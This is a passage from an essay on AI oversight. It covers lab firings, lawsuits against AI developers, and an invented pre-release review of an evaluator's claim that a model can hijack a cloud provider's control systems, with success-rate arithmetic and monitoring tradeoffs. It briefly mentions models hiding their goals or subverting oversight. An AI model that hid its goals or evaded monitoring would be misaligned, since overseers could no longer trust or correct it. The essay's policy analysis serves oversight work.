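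Outsiders can't tell from this who is right. OpenAI may have evidence that it can't decently publish, and the researchers can't rebut an accusation they haven't seen. Either way, an OpenAI employee who now wants to show METR a worrying result knows that three colleagues lost their jobs over the handling of information, but doesn't know what they did wrong. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* reports that the letter asked OpenAI to set out how staff may work with outside groups "so that no one has to guess where the shifting lines now are". OpenAI told its staff that it strongly agreed with the letter's recommendations, and it could easily show this by publishing such rules.

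SB 53 would only partly help the three. It does not list METR as a recipient, so it does not protect sharing a result with METR. It might protect Korbak's warnings to his managers if he had reasonable cause to think they described a specific and substantial danger, but a general worry about losing a monitoring method may not be specific enough.

### Going to court

Outsiders with no access can sue. On 12 November 2026, Public Citizen and three other nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco. According to Athrappully's *AI Labs Say Their Tech Could Kill Everyone* (2026), the nonprofits want a court order barring each company from developing or deploying any system more capable than its current best model.

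The suit relies on California's unfair competition law, which private plaintiffs can use only if they have lost money or property. According to Boston 25 News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*, the nonprofits claim they had to divert resources from other work to deal with the dangers. The California Supreme Court accepted a similar argument from a doctors' association in 2023, which lends their argument some support.

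The complaint draws on recent hacking incidents and on the companies' own statements about catastrophe. Amodei, for example, has put the chance that AI goes "really, really badly" at 1 in 4. That estimate may help the plaintiffs because it is evidence that the company knew of a danger and carried on, but coming from a chief executive doesn't make it a more reliable forecast.

The suit is a clumsy way to challenge one release, though. The judge has to decide whether a business practice is unlawful, not whether a particular model can do what an analysis claims. The plaintiffs want a freeze on five companies, so a judge who thought one model needed another month of testing would have to find a much smaller remedy. The case could also take years. Its most useful result might be the documents the plaintiffs could demand if it lasts long enough.

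A public authority has an easier time in court because it doesn't have to show a loss of its own. California's attorney general sued OpenAI four days later over the Hugging Face attack, calling the attack "entirely foreseeable", according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). OpenAI replied that he was singling the company out over a problem every major developer has found, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). Florida came closer to asking for a licensing system. In September it asked a judge to stop OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight, and that request was still pending in mid-November, according to Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division*.

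### An invented case, three weeks before release

The following hypothetical case applies procedures from nuclear regulation to an AI company. No developer is known to use the whole sequence.

A company plans to release a model in 21 days. An outside evaluator sends it a draft report claiming that the model can use an ordinary customer's account at a cloud provider to take over the provider's control systems, which would expose thousands of businesses at once. The evidence is thin because the model succeeded in only two of 40 attempts on a practice network, and in one of those it used a password that someone may have left there by accident.

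| Days before release | Step | Who does it |
|---|---|---|
| 21 | Log the claim, the evidence and the model version | The evaluator and a risk officer |
| 20 | Screen the claim | The risk officer, who does not report to the product team |
| 19 | Commission a rerun and notify the decision-makers | The risk officer |
| 18 to 8 | Review the claim | Two specialists from another organisation |
| 5 | Decide in writing | The chief executive |
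| 4 to 2 | Hear an appeal | A committee of the board |
| 0 | Publish a note of the disagreement | The company and the evaluator |

The officer suspects that the stray password explains everything, but forwards the claim because it would change the release decision if true. At this point, the officer could reject the claim only by citing an existing technical answer.

The chief executive and the board must be notified the same day another organisation is asked for a rerun. The NRC's 1978 policy similarly required notice when outside analysis was requested. The notice contains the evaluator's own summary, with the officer's doubts written separately. Under the 1978 policy, notice could be avoided by not requesting outside analysis. To close that loophole, the officer has to send a notice by day 18 even if nobody has commissioned anything.

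In the invented case, the reviewers and the evaluator agree on one written question, whether the model can do this without leftover passwords. The reviewers clean the network and run the model 200 times, and it succeeds three times, a rate of 1.5 percent (95 percent confidence interval about 0.3 to 4.3 percent). METR's review of Anthropic's February risk report is a useful precedent for working quickly from written exchanges. Anthropic answered more than two dozen questions for it, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*.

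The evaluator had overstated the rate, but an attacker can keep trying. If *p* is the chance of success on each attempt and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is:

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

With *p* at 1.5 percent, 100 attempts give a 78 percent chance. Monitoring changes this, because failed attempts can get the attacker's account closed. If each failure leads to a ban with probability *d*, the chance that one account succeeds before the company closes it is:

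*p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*) × *d*)

Suppose the company's monitors catch one failure in five. An attacker's chance of success then falls to about 7 percent per account, but an attacker with ten accounts would succeed about half the time. So the decision depends less on the disputed success rate than on how easily someone can open another account.

The chief executive therefore releases the model on time, but only to customers whose identity the company has checked, and postpones the general release by a month. Under the written decision, one confirmed attempt against a real provider would end even this limited access. The evaluator appeals, arguing that the one-in-five figure came from company staff imitating attackers, and that staff may be easier to catch than real attackers. The board committee keeps the limited release but requires an outside test of the monitors before the general release.

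The public note includes the claim, the test result, the decision and the evaluator's remaining objection, but omits the method of attack. METR did something similar when Anthropic planned changes to its February report in response to criticism, publishing both its original review and an updated one and explaining the differences.

The company could have excluded the claim if the reviewers had traced both successes to the password and the model had then failed without it. Failures alone would be weak grounds for exclusion, because even 200 in a row are compatible, at 95 percent confidence, with a true success rate as high as 1.5 percent. To show with the same confidence that the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is below 10 percent, the reviewers would need about 2,850 straight failures. These would cost about $480,000 at the $168 median cost of GPT-6.2 Astra's runs on the UK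 institute's network. Finding the mistake that produced a false alarm usually costs much less than outweighing it with more runs.

Releasing a model under monitoring makes sense if the company can see attempts to cause serious harm and withdraw access before the harm occurs. A company that lets people download the model can't withdraw access, because it can't take back the copies. It would have to choose between excluding the claim and delaying the release.

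Delay is justified if the reviewers reproduce the capability with the real safeguards switched on, or if they can't finish in time and the harm would be irreversible. It is also justified if the evidence is weak because the developer refused reviewers the access they needed to strengthen it. Otherwise a developer could get a claim dismissed by making it hard to check.

### Objections to borrowing the procedure

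A licensing board and the Commission can refuse a US reactor applicant a permit, whereas the appeal in the invented case ends with the company's own directors. Much of the useful work in the nuclear cases did happen without a licensing board. At Susquehanna, for example, NRC staff asked awkward questions and the power company improved the plant before anyone ordered it to, but the company knew the NRC could order changes. No internal procedure creates that pressure, so the objection stands unless a government takes the power to stop a release.

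A related complaint is that the company judges its own case. The NRC does this too when an office director decides a DPO, though the director does not earn money from the licence. Embedded evaluators reduce the problem by making bad decisions harder to hide, but *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that they can't fix it. METR discloses social ties between its staff and AI companies, and Anthropic can revoke whatever authority it grants. Anthropic compares the arrangement to resident bank examiners, but a bank can't remove its examiners. Gyges wrote before the October terms appeared, and METR has since published findings that were uncomfortable for Anthropic. The strongest version of the argument, that METR is no check at all, therefore looks wrong, though the point about revocable authority still stands.

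Three weeks can be enough time to review dissent before a release. That is 15 working days, and the NRC finished its two trial nonconcurrences in half that time. Reviewers can also rerun a hacking test in days, which was not possible with a tsunami. The company chooses its own release date and can start the log months earlier, when the first test versions exist. Three weeks is too short for claims that no quick test can settle, such as whether a model is hiding its goals. Apollo has four months for its questions about subversion and may still not get an answer. For those claims, the company has to decide under uncertainty or move the release date.

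Secrecy is mainly a problem for the public. A chief executive can read the method of attack and the training details, so there is no good reason to withhold them from decision-makers. Outsiders have to rely on a summary. In its assessment of Anthropic, METR included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, though it found some redactions hard to describe without revealing what was withheld. Such a table is useful because it shows readers how much they are taking on trust, but they still can't check the conclusion.

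Weak claims are more likely to overwhelm reviewers here than at the NRC, which gets about ten formal dissents a year. Evaluators now use AI agents to sift evidence, and agents can produce alarming findings faster than people can read them. After the Hugging Face investigation, Ryan Greenblatt, one of the outside researchers, wrote that the agents' analyses were often "missing key details, wrong, overconfident, or really hard to understand". The company could require every claim to include the logs of at least one run and the name of a person who has read them. It could also spot-check a few of the claims it rejects. At the UK institute's median cost, rerunning 200 attempts would cost about $34,000, so doing this for fifty claims a year would cost $1.7 million, plus the reviewers' time. A large developer can afford that, but a small one would find it harder. Requiring logs would also shut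 out people who have an argument but no access to the model, like the retired engineer with the dam memo.
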